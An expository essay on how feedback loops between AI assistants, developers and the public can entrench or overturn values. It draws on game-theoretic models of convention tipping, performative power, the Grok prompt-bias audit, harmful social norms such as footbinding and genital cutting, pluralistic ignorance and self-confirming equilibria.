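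The threshold for changing a convention can also be very different from the threshold for changing it back. In one case in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a committed group of 3 per cent was enough to replace one word with another, but changing back required more than 63 per cent. So if a small group changes a convention, another group of the same size may be unable to restore it.

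Human societies may behave differently. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared 12 openly available models with published results on people. Ten of them formed conventions. The committed agents overturned the convention in seven of these, which took 20 to 40 per cent of the population, compared with 21 to 25 per cent among people. But copies of one model share leanings from the start, which makes agreement easier than among people. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list of names in a different order, seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement every time, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. And since any name works as well as any other, the experiments can't show whether a population would give up a convention that harmed it.

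### How long a society stays where it is

Real people sometimes break a convention by mistake, as an experiment or in rebellion, and if enough of them do so at once, the convention can collapse. Given unlimited time, this will happen to any convention, so the starting point can't matter forever. In the early 1990s, the economists Dean Foster, Peyton Young, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob worked out what happens in the very long run.

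Suppose ten people share one of two customs. In each round, everyone follows the custom that would have worked best in the previous round, except that each person has a 5 per cent chance of doing the opposite. Custom A collapses if at least four people depart from it at once, while custom B collapses only if at least seven do. Four or more people depart about once in 970 rounds, and seven or more about once in 12 million. The group therefore spends about 99.99 per cent of its time with custom B, whichever custom it started with. This share approaches 100 per cent as departures become rarer, and a state with this property is called *stochastically stable*.

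The stochastically stable custom is the one that is hardest to leave, which may not be the one people like best. For example, custom A might make everyone better off if they all follow it, but be risky for anyone unsure what the others will do. Custom B could then win in the long run because it is safer.

A large society may never reach its long-run outcome. In a group of a hundred people with the same customs and proportional thresholds, custom A would collapse about once in $10^{25}$ rounds. At one round per second, this is tens of millions of times the age of the universe. In theory, custom B would still win eventually, but in practice a group that started with custom A would keep it.

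Escape can be much faster if people respond only to those around them, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose the hundred people stand in a ring, each looks only at the two people next to them, and one neighbour using custom B is enough to make a person choose B. If two neighbours switch from A to B in the same round, they keep each other on B and the people on either side of them switch too, so B spreads around the whole ring. Some pair of neighbours switches together about once every five rounds, and the spread then takes about 50 more.

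If a widely used AI learns from everyone and gives everyone similar answers, people may take their cues from the average of the whole society instead of from their neighbours, which would make a settled value harder to dislodge. But a new version of the AI can also change the advice that millions of people receive on the same day. Many of them could then abandon the value at once, which would almost never happen if people changed their minds independently.

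## How much say do developers have over a society's long-run values?

Whether a release gives its developer a lasting say over what people value depends on where the developer intervenes in the loop. The developer can choose the first model's values and let retraining determine the values of later models. It can put its own values into the model at every release. Or it can let the model learn from users and choose only the reference data, which stay the same every round.

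### The first model's values

The equations of Tomašev and colleagues show how much the first model's values count when people learn nothing from their environment. As before, $V$ is a person's values, $M$ the assistant's estimate of them, $\alpha$ the assistant's influence and $r$ its learning rate:

$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V),\qquad \dot M=r(V-M)$$

If we multiply the first equation by $r$ and the second by $\alpha$, the right-hand sides become equal and opposite, so they add up to zero:

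$$r\dot V+\alpha\dot M=0$$

The quantity $rV+\alpha M$ therefore never changes. Meanwhile $V$ and $M$ move toward each other until they are equal. Since $rV+\alpha M$ must still have its original value at that point, both settle at

$$\frac{r\,V_0+\alpha\,M_0}{r+\alpha}$$

where $V_0$ and $M_0$ are the starting values. The model's starting values count for $\alpha/(\alpha+r)$ of the result. With the default settings, $\alpha$ and $r$ are both 0.1, so this share is one half. A public that gives privacy a weight of 60 and a model that starts at 40 would both end at 50.

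The first section's privacy example has a conserved quantity too, although its first model counted for 40 per cent: $0.6\times 60+0.4\times 40=52$.

In this model, the developer chooses $M_0$, which is what the assistant assumes about a new user before it has learned anything. The developer has more say when the assistant learns slowly. The developer's assumption counts for 91 per cent of the result if $r$ is 0.01, but only 17 per cent if $r$ is 0.5.

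Any learning from the environment eventually removes this influence. Suppose 60 is also the weight that works best, and people learn from experience at the default rate of 0.05. A first model at 40 pulls the public's weight down to about 53 after 11 steps, but the public's weight is back at 59 after 100 steps and ends at 60. The return is much slower if people can learn little from experience. At a learning rate of 0.001, the public's weight would still be about 54 after 1,000 steps.

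A developer who sets only the first model's values can therefore have a permanent influence if nothing outside the loop pulls people back, or if the loop has several resting points and the first model's values determine which one it reaches, as in the last section. Otherwise, the developer has to keep intervening.

### Values put back at every release

Suppose the developer holds the assistant at 40 and never lets it learn from users. People then settle where the pull of the assistant balances the pull of experience, at

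$$V=\frac{\alpha M+wE}{\alpha+w}$$

where $E$ is the environment and $w$ is how fast people learn from it. With the default settings, the developer's values count for two thirds of the result, and the public stays at about 47 for as long as the developer keeps this up.

Most developers train each release partly on what people say and partly toward values of their own. We can add this to the model by letting the assistant move toward the developer's chosen value at rate $k$ while it learns from the person at rate $r$. The table shows where a public that starts at 60 ends up if the developer's value is 40.

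| What the developer does | No learning from the environment | Default learning, with the environment at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets only the first model's values | 50 | 60 |
| Also pulls each release weakly toward 40 ($k=0.01$) | 40 | 57 |
| Pulls as strongly as the assistant learns ($k=0.1$) | 40 | 50 |
| Never lets the assistant learn | 40 | 47 |

When people learn nothing from experience, even the weak pull eventually moves the public all the way to the developer's value, because nothing counteracts it. The remaining distance halves only about every 140 steps.

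A weak pull is also harder to notice. If the public is at 47 and its assistant is fixed at 40, they permanently disagree by 7 points, and some people may stop using the assistant. With the weak pull and default learning, the public has moved 3 points but disagrees with its assistant by only 1.5.

### Choosing the reference data

A developer can also steer the loop by choosing the reference data, without adjusting the model's values directly. As the last section showed, the content of this data largely determines where a loop ends if the data makes up enough of each training round. Wei and colleagues used this result to design an algorithm that takes the cost of collecting each kind of example and finds a cheap set of reference data that keeps chosen kinds of output above a minimum share.

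They tested it on their image generator, with simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, and set a minimum share of 8 per cent each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks. When evenly mixed reference data made up half of each training round, all four were below the minimum after 20 rounds. The designed data kept all four above it while making up only a third of each round, but cost about 7 per cent more.

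Wei and colleagues present this as a way to protect rare content. But the algorithm needs only a list of features and minimum shares, so a developer could use it to keep any viewpoint in circulation, including one that users would otherwise abandon.

### Measuring a developer's influence

These calculations depend on how strongly an assistant influences people, which nobody knows for values. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined a quantity that researchers could measure. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change that it could cause in a group of people by changing its algorithm:

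$$P=\max_{a}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(x_i,\,x_i^{a}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the group, $x_i$ is what person $i$ does now, and $x_i^{a}$ is what they would do if the firm took action $a$. The function $d$ gives the expected distance between $x_i$ and $x_i^{a}$, and "max" selects the most powerful action the firm could take.

Hardt and his co-authors prove that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering people instead of just learning from them. They compare a firm with no performative power to a small trader who has to accept the market price, and a firm with a lot of it to a trader large enough to influence that price.

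The effect of any change a firm could make is a lower bound on the effect of its most powerful action, so a useful estimate doesn't require finding that action. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used this to study search engines. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that secretly rearranged their search results at random, and the researchers collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 per cent. When the researchers combined lower placement with advertisements or shopping boxes, the reduction reached 66 per cent.

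A similar extension could measure an AI developer's power over values by quietly adding an instruction to a chatbot, such as to mention the benefits of sharing data, for a random half of the participants. Some months later, the researchers would compare the two halves' answers to a values questionnaire. If the instruction moved users by 5 points on average and 40 per cent of the public used the chatbot, the developer's performative power over the public would be at least 2 points. The true figure could be higher because another instruction might work better, and because the definition counts movement in either direction, while opposite movements cancel out in an average.

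The design would need two changes to study values. The search experiment could draw a new arrangement for every search because a click happens at once. Values may change only after months of use, so each person would have to keep the same version throughout. The search experiment also relied on one person's clicks not affecting another's. People pass on values, so the researchers might have to assign whole towns or schools to one version to capture what spreads from users to their friends.

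Even a good measurement would capture only the effect of a single change. The long-run effect depends on whether the developer repeats that change. Hardt's loop amplifies a slant that every release adds again, while a slant added only once fades.

### Published values

Some developers publish the values they try to give every model they release. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models direct them within those limits, and users direct them within whatever remains.

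Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the revised Spec warning that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" would undermine human agency. The model may point out something a user has overlooked, such as that they will probably regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has made.

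Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and in the version published in January 2026 it asks its model, Claude, to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. It explains that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution also affects training directly, because Anthropic has Claude use it to write and rank training examples. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action and Anthropic's reliance on character and virtue.

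Both documents discourage deliberate steering, but a feedback loop can form without it. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had instructions not to argue for any value, and people's priorities still shifted for a few minutes. The new Spec also tells models to follow relevant social norms. If earlier models helped shape those norms, a model that follows them will pass on that influence.

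The October revision shows how much one company can decide, because a few people at OpenAI changed the guidance for every user at once. Mowshowitz notes that they removed or scaled back guidance on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks these were values and that downplaying them was a mistake.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a reason OpenAI publishes the Model Spec is that it doesn't want control of AI to be concentrated in a few hands, and it wants more people to understand AI and help shape it. Publication lets outsiders such as Mowshowitz compare versions and object, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to listen to them.

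### One line in a prompt

A company can also change an AI's slant without retraining it. On the social network X, users can press "Explain this post" to get background on a post from the chatbot Grok. X has published the instructions Grok receives, which include four guidelines on what makes a good answer. Tsirtsis and colleagues used them to audit the feature.

They took 78 posts about abortion that were still online, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They made the request for each post five times, and Grok answered each time with three one-sentence claims, which produced 1,170 claims. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then labelled each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

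Of Grok's claims in answer to pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it, while for pro-life posts most claims supported the post and only 4 per cent opposed it. After allowing for repeated answers to the same post, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated a *support bias* of 0.24 (95 per cent range 0.09 to 0.38), meaning that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

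To find the cause, they removed the guidelines one at a time. Each guideline changed the mix of claims differently, but only one significantly increased both the support bias and the contradiction bias, which is how much more often Grok contradicted pro-choice posts than pro-life ones. This guideline asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", and including it raised the support bias by 0.20. Without it, both biases were too small to distinguish from zero.

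The audit is unusually clear evidence of control, because it traces a political slant to a single line that X could delete in minutes. It is weaker evidence of intent, since the line doesn't mention abortion and whoever wrote it may not have foreseen the effect. The audit covered one topic, used a language model as judge, and didn't test whether readers changed their minds.

Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law would prevent such a slant. The EU's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections or voting, but a button that explains posts has no declared purpose of that kind. It is also unclear whether the Act requires developers to test whether their models push people's texts in one direction, or to disclose it if they do.

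### Government pressure

Governments can use the same methods through the companies they regulate or buy from. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard extended this to training data. Developers have to reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful, including material that breaches those values.

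In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. The order covers only what the government buys, so developers can sell a different model to everyone else. But training and testing separate versions costs money, so a large customer's preferences may end up in the model the public uses.

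A government might not even need to influence training if it can write a model's instructions. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested how models' support for restricting rights changed when their instructions argued for government authority or for individual rights. When the instructions favoured the government, average support from Google's Gemma 3 came close to the maximum of 5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 changed the least. Developers can evidently train a model to be harder for others to redirect, but if they don't make the effort, whoever writes the instructions can change the positions it takes.

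### Would competition limit this power?

If people can easily switch to another assistant, a developer that pushes its own values may lose its users. Competition limits performative power in the same way in a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, where people adjust something about themselves to get a favourable decision, as loan applicants might. A monopoly can demand a lot of adjustment, but when there are two equally good firms, people choose whichever demands less, and each firm's performative power falls to zero.

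A monopoly's influence is also limited in the model, because nobody makes an adjustment whose burden outweighs the service's advantage over their best alternative. A developer whose assistant is only slightly better than a search engine could therefore demand only small adjustments.

Both results depend on people noticing what the firm asks of them. A loan applicant who must first pay off a debt knows what that will cost, but someone whose views drift while using an assistant may not feel they have given anything up. Users who don't notice a slant have no reason to switch, and most participants in Williams-Ceci's study thought the slanted suggestions were balanced.

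Competition also leaves the feedback loop in place. Hardt and colleagues analyse a market in which each person picks one of many similar firms at random. No firm can move the public much by itself, so each fits its model to people as they are. But all the firms' models together have partly shaped those people. As the number of firms grows, the market approaches a performatively stable point like the one a single firm would reach by retraining. Competition would then take control over long-run values away from every developer without giving it to the public.

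If the firms colluded, together they would have as much power as a monopoly. Similar models could have much the same effect without collusion. The editing biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured were largely similar across model families, possibly because developers trained the models on much of the same internet text. Suppose five developers each have a fifth of the users and a slant of 5 points. If the slants point in random directions, they partly cancel out, and the average slant across all users is typically about 2 points. If they all point the same way, the average is 5 points, as it would be under a monopoly. Government rules that apply to every developer in a country would also align their slants.

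The similarity of the models weakens the argument that competition limits developers' influence, but it also weakens the claim that developers choose these values. If the models share a slant because they were trained on the same text, the people who wrote that text are partly responsible for it.

Users can also limit a developer's influence by adapting an assistant to themselves. In Tomašev and colleagues' equations, an assistant that learns quickly about its user soon loses the developer's starting assumptions. In Hardt and colleagues' model, however, personalisation increases a firm's power, because the firm can choose whatever will influence each person most. The difference lies in how the firm uses what it knows about the user, which the user usually can't see.

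### Imperfect control

Developers can't reliably give a model the values they have written down. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' editing experiment, the models shifted the opinions expressed despite explicit instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

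This reduces how much developers can decide, but not how much their models can influence people. A developer may have a great deal of performative power and little idea of the direction in which it is moving people. An unintended slant can also be as persistent as a chosen one. If the slant comes from a company's instructions to its raters, and the company reuses them for every release, each new model receives the slant again, and the public moves as far as if someone had planned it.

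## Can a stable, widely followed norm be harmful?

Long before AI, societies kept customs that harmed their own members, some of them for centuries. In one common definition, a *social norm* is a pattern of behaviour that people prefer to follow as long as most others follow it and think people ought to. A behaviour can meet this definition without benefiting anyone.

### Footbinding and genital cutting

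For most of the last thousand years, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. They bent a girl's toes under her foot and kept it tightly wrapped day and night, to shape it into a point about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died, and the survivors could barely leave the house. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish the practice in 1665, with severe penalties, and failed. It lasted until the early twentieth century, then ended within a generation. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate fell from 94 per cent in 1899 to zero in 1919.

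In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) attributed both the long persistence of footbinding and its sudden end to the marriage market. Parents expected that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet, so they bound their daughters' feet even if they disliked the custom. Mackie gave the same explanation for female genital cutting in Africa, which has no known health benefits and can cause infection, infertility and death. He stressed that the mothers who arrange it love their daughters and want the best for them.

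Efferson, Vogt and colleagues' *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* expresses this account as a small model. Two families meet at random to consider a marriage, which succeeds only if both cut their daughters and want cut brides, or neither does. Suppose a marriage adds 10 to a family's payoff and cutting subtracts 4, mainly because of the daughter's pain and ill health.

| | The other family cuts | The other family doesn't cut |
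|---|---|---|
| Your family cuts | 6 | −4 |
| Your family doesn't cut | 0 | 10 |

In a community where everyone cuts, each family gets 6. A family that stops alone avoids the harm, which counts as 4, but loses the marriage, which is worth 10, and gets 0. So no family stops, although they would all get 10 if they stopped together. This remains true for more harmful practices until the harm reaches the full value of a marriage. If the harm were 9, each family would get only 1, which is still better than 0.

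If a share $p$ of families cut, cutting has an average payoff of $10p-4$ and not cutting has an average payoff of $10(1-p)$. These are equal when $p$ is 70 per cent. Cutting spreads to everyone above that share and disappears below it. Reformers in a community where everyone cuts would therefore have to persuade more than 30 per cent of families to stop at the same time. In general, the boundary is $(b+c)/(2b)$, where $b$ is the value of a marriage and $c$ is the harm from cutting.

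From 1874, members of Chinese anti-footbinding societies pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge about sons ensured that the daughters would find husbands. One society eventually had 300,000 members.

Mackie argues that education alone may not end such a custom, because people can all know it is bad and still be unable to give it up. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, about 60 per cent wanted to abolish genital cutting, yet 66 per cent of the women and half of the men planned it for their own daughters. The beliefs that justify a custom can also persist. Some groups in Nigeria believed that a baby would die if its head touched the clitoris during birth, and no parent would risk a child's life to test this.

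The anthropologist Hill Gates doubted that the pledges had done much to end footbinding. Hardly anyone in Gates's surveys remembered a campaign against footbinding, and Gates argued that the practice declined because factory-made textiles replaced those that women with bound feet had made at home. Mackie thought the two explanations were compatible.

### A test in Sudan

If the payoff table describes real communities, then in each community either nearly all families cut their daughters or nearly none do. Efferson and colleagues checked this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer questions about cutting truthfully, so the researchers collected data at the medical examination girls have when they start school. Families in Gezira put henna on a girl's feet when they cut her, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of nearly all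 the girls' feet, and doctors asked each girl about cutting, using the local word for it.

In one community, every girl had undergone cutting. The rates in the other 44 fell between none and all, with no gap separating cutting communities from non-cutting ones. Families who cut their daughters were often next-door neighbors of families who didn't.

A single community might still contain two separate marriage markets, one for each practice. Efferson and colleagues extended the model to allow for this and found that such a mixture would not be stable. They also tested whether 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut girls with good words or bad ones. Two rival norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one, close to neutral.

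This did not make the practice in Gezira less harmful, but something other than coordination must have been sustaining much of it. Efferson and colleagues suggest religious belief, ideas about femininity, or men with enough power to demand proof of fidelity. They don't rule out the marriage market altogether, since some people in every community said their family would refuse a marriage over cutting.

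How to end cutting depends on what sustains it. Development agencies were spending millions of dollars a year on programmes that gather families to declare publicly that they will stop, in the hope that the rest will follow. According to an article from the University of Zurich, such declarations may just attract families who were already inclined to stop. But Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that the study had not tested any interventions, so it can't show that declarations fail. Mackie later reported that villagers in Senegal had invented the pledge themselves, and that it had succeeded in Malicounda. Coordination may sustain cutting in some places and private conviction in others.

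### Norms that most people privately reject

American students often go along with heavy drinking on campus despite private misgivings. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes a survey in which almost two thirds of students chose a moderate statement about drinking as their own view, and fewer than a fifth chose a more permissive one. Yet over 60 per cent thought a more permissive statement described the general attitude on campus.

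In what psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*, most people privately reject a norm but follow it because they believe most others accept it, and their behaviour gives others more evidence that the norm is popular. The mistaken belief can also be self-fulfilling, like the rumour about Merton's bank. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that male students' private attitudes moved over time toward what they wrongly took to be the average view.

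Schroeder and Prentice tested whether correcting the mistake would change behaviour. Soon after arriving at Princeton, 452 new students joined discussions about alcohol. Some groups talked about how students misjudge each other's attitudes, while others talked about making responsible decisions. Four to six months later, students who had learned about the misjudgment reported drinking significantly less.

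The same kind of mistake can keep women out of work. Saudi husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives worked outside the home. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups from the same neighbourhood, and asked them anonymously whether women should be allowed to do so. Eighty-seven per cent said yes, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their group had.

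Bursztyn and colleagues then told a random half of the men the true number, and offered every man a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Thirty-two per cent of the men who had heard the number chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found work.

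The men might have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues used a *list experiment* in a national survey. Some men saw a list of statements that included the one about women's work, and others saw the same list without it. Each man said only how many statements he agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The difference between the two average counts put support at 80 per cent, almost the same as the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

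*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated this underestimate among students at a university in Riyadh. But the pattern differed markedly for questions about how women's work affects their families, so people who misjudge opinion on one question may not misjudge it on a related one.

### Enforcing a norm without believing in it

People sometimes punish others for breaking a norm that they themselves dislike. Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy modelled this in 2005 as the *Emperor's Dilemma*, after the story in which everyone praises an emperor's imaginary clothes. In their model, a few true believers support a norm that almost everyone else privately opposes. Other people give in under pressure and then worry that they will look insincere, so they criticise those who break the norm. This makes the critics look like believers and puts pressure on more people to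 comply.

Whether this spreads depends on how much of society people can see. Suppose there are ten believers among a thousand people, and everyone else starts to follow and enforce the norm once a quarter of the people they can see are enforcing it. If everyone can see everyone, only 1 per cent are enforcing the norm, so it doesn't spread. If people instead stand in a ring and see only the two nearest people on each side, one believer makes up a quarter of the people that each of the believer's four neighbours can see, so all four start enforcing the norm. The next two people on each side follow, and eventually all thousand people enforce a norm that 990 of them oppose. In the original model, too, unpopular norms spread when people saw only their neighbours, but not when everyone could see everyone.

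Willer, Kuwabara and Macy observed false enforcement at a wine tasting in 2009. People who had gone along with the group's opinion under social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who disagreed.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. Suppose each person loses 5 points by following a custom, but nine neighbours each take 2 points from anyone who breaks it. Breaking the custom then means losing 18 points, so people follow it. Punishing others takes effort, and each neighbour might prefer to leave it to the rest. But if people also punish those who fail to punish, neighbours lose points by staying out of it too. The argument depends only on the size of these losses, so it applies equally to a custom that feeds the poor and one that hurts everybody.

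In an experiment at Monash University, students played a game in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could put up to 20 tokens into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.2 tokens to every member of the group, so the group got back only 0.8 tokens for each one it put in. Players who couldn't punish each other contributed 0.7 tokens per round on average. When they could pay one token to take three from another player, contributions rose to 3.4, and most of the punishment went to players who gave little. The extra contributions cost each player about 11 tokens over the game, before counting the cost of the punishment.

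The researchers then described the game to other students and paid them for guessing the most common opinion of each possible contribution. More than half guessed "very inappropriate" for contributing nothing, although that was the only choice that wasted no money. The students were probably applying an everyday norm of fairness or generosity to a game where it did harm.

### When do people abandon a bad norm?

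Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied norms that help people at first and later harm them, unlike the Melbourne game, where contributing was wasteful from the start. They divided 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In every round, participants met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one they began to earn more from green, until green was better for everyone. Participants knew this change was happening. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was largest for the first people to abandon blue.

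Let $b$ be the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and $p$ the maximum penalty. In the researchers' model, once a share

$$\frac12-\frac{b}{2p}$$

of the society has switched, even people who don't expect their own choice to speed up the change do better by switching too. If the gain is 40 per cent of the maximum penalty, this tipping threshold is 30 per cent. The model predicted that societies would almost always change if the threshold was below 35 per cent and almost never if it was much higher.

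| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 43 per cent | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30 per cent | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23 per cent | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40 per cent on average | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43 per cent | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43 per cent | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43 per cent | 1 of 6 |
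| Public information about preferences | 43 per cent | 4 of 6 |
| Poll on preferences | 43 per cent | 5 of 6 |

The prediction was correct for 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. In the standard game, everyone ended up preferring green, but no society adopted it. A bad norm can therefore survive even when people aren't mistaken about what others want.

Participants who could set the penalty raised it over time, although lowering it would have made change easier. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler explain in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that even people who wanted green chose high penalties, because attempts at change were costly while they lasted. The article counts ten changes out of twelve with a poll or public information, one more than the earlier paper does.

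Information about preferences helped much more than information about choices. A poll let would-be reformers see that most people wanted to leave blue. When they instead got instant updates on others' choices, they mostly saw that everyone was still choosing blue, and they made fewer attempts at change than in the standard game.

The participants were students choosing colours for money in sessions of just over an hour. Real norms also involve convictions, like those that seem to sustain cutting in Gezira, and a poll would not change convictions so easily.

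### Which of these pressures could an AI loop share?

The gap between the model and the public can close without any social pressure, as it did in the first section's privacy example. A user who ignores an assistant's advice on app permissions doesn't lose a marriage or pay a fine. If only the AI's influence sustains a harmful value, each person can abandon it on their own once they notice the harm. A loop is more dangerous when it strengthens pressure people already put on each other.

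AI could make norms much easier to enforce. People lose time, money or friends when they punish others, which limits how much they do it. A platform could have a language model flag or criticise every post that breaks a norm, with almost no effort or expense. Training can also work rather like punishment, since a reward model gives low scores to the kinds of answers that raters dislike, even if those answers would have helped the user.

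On the other hand, a widely used assistant might prevent false enforcement from spreading. In the Emperor's Dilemma, an unpopular norm spreads because people can see only their neighbours, and an assistant could tell them what the whole society thinks. This would help only if the assistant had learned what people think privately, but its training data may contain mainly what they say in public.

Suppose 20 per cent of people sincerely support a norm, and the rest pretend to support it whenever they believe most others do. A developer trains an assistant on public posts, where everyone seems to support it. Users ask the assistant what most people think, read that support is universal, and keep pretending, so the next model learns the same thing. If the developer instead trains the assistant on anonymous surveys, it will report that only 20 per cent support the norm. Once users believe this,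 they stop pretending, and their public posts also show 20 per cent support. Both levels of public support sustain themselves, even though people's private values are the same in each case.

The assistant's choice of which facts to report therefore matters, as does their accuracy. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, accurate information about people's choices discouraged reformers, while accurate information about their preferences encouraged them. An assistant that correctly described how people behave could help preserve a norm that most of them would like to drop. Developers could measure private opinion with anonymous surveys or list experiments. People may also be franker with a chatbot than in public posts, if they trust that nobody else will read the conversation.

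Accurate reports of private opinion can end a norm only if it rests on a misunderstanding of that opinion. In the Saudi experiment, learning the true number made no difference to men who had not underestimated it. And if most families in a community sincerely believe in cutting, they would learn from an accurate report that they are the majority, which could make it harder for the others to refuse.

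The timing of a survey matters too, because private opinion can shift to match public behaviour, as it did among the male students. If people in a loop slowly came to believe what they had only pretended to believe, an anonymous survey would show early on that they were pretending, but a later one would find sincere support.

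## Why might a loop never reveal its own errors?

Parents who bound their daughters' feet could see the harm they were doing. A loop can also contain an error that nobody sees, because everything that people and developers observe is consistent with it. This can happen even when they ignore no evidence, because the evidence that would correct them may never exist.

### Right about everything they see

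Levine and Fudenberg (1993) coined the term *self-confirming equilibrium* for a situation in which everyone does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens as a result. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, but since nobody does, nobody observes anything that contradicts them.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) illustrates this with a central bank that chooses between high and low inflation. The bank values low unemployment at 2 points and low inflation at 1. Unemployment will be low whatever the bank does, but the bank believes low inflation would cause high unemployment.

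| Policy | Points the bank expects | Points it would get |
|---|---|---|
| High inflation | 2 | 2 |
| Low inflation | 1 | 3 |

The bank chooses high inflation, expects 2 points and gets 2. (The paper prints this payoff as 1, but its numbers add up to 2.) The bank would discover its mistake only by trying the policy it never chooses.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because if the bank wrongly believed that a new policy would work, it would try the policy and find out. The false beliefs that last are those that stop people from trying something good. Fudenberg and Levine simulated a decision-maker who could keep a familiar policy or try a new one that was better but looked worse. A decision-maker who cared little about the future never tried the new policy. A more patient one, who valued each period at nine tenths of the one before, tried it if it looked slightly worse but never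 if it looked much worse, even though the new policy was a bigger improvement in that case.

People in laboratory games sometimes lose money without discovering their mistake. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Responders who refuse a low offer know they are giving up money. Proposers can lose money without knowing it, because they never learn which other offers would have been accepted. Fudenberg and Levine estimate that these unknowing losses are three to five times as large as the responders' knowing losses.

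### Departures that mislead

Even when someone tries an alternative, the result can support the mistake. In another of their examples, two countries can each grant foreign investors a monopoly or make them compete. A unit of investment produces a total benefit of 3 under monopoly and 4 under competition, but the investor's share is 2 under monopoly and 1 under competition. An international agency has both countries grant monopolies. Occasionally one government refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other country, so the agency sees competition yield nothing. If both countries refused at once, the investor would stay in both, and each would get 4.

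The data accurately show what happens when one country acts alone. In the same way, a Chinese family that left its daughter's feet unbound might have failed to find her a husband, and its neighbours would have taken this as proof that natural feet ruin a girl's prospects. A developer could make the same mistake if it gave 1 per cent of users an assistant that refuses to share their location, and half their apps stopped working because the app makers had designed them for users who share it. These users would complain, and the developer would conclude that people don't want privacy.

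### A central bank with a wrong model

The economist Thomas Sargent studied a bank that learns from data and still gets stuck. The numbers here come from QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, a lecture based on Sargent's work. Unemployment $U$ depends on the difference between inflation $\pi$ and the inflation that the public expects, $\pi^e$, all in per cent:

$$U = 5-(\pi-\pi^e)$$

Only surprise inflation reduces unemployment, so inflation that everyone expects has no benefit. The bank wants to minimize $U^2+\pi^2$, so its best policy is zero inflation, which leaves unemployment at 5 per cent and gives a loss of 25.

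But the bank doesn't know that expectations matter. It fits a straight line to past data and gets

$$U = 10-\pi$$

According to this line, zero inflation would mean 10 per cent unemployment and a loss of 100. The best point on the line is 5 per cent inflation with 5 per cent unemployment, for a loss of 50. The bank therefore aims for 5 per cent inflation, the public comes to expect it, and unemployment is 5 per cent, as the line predicted.

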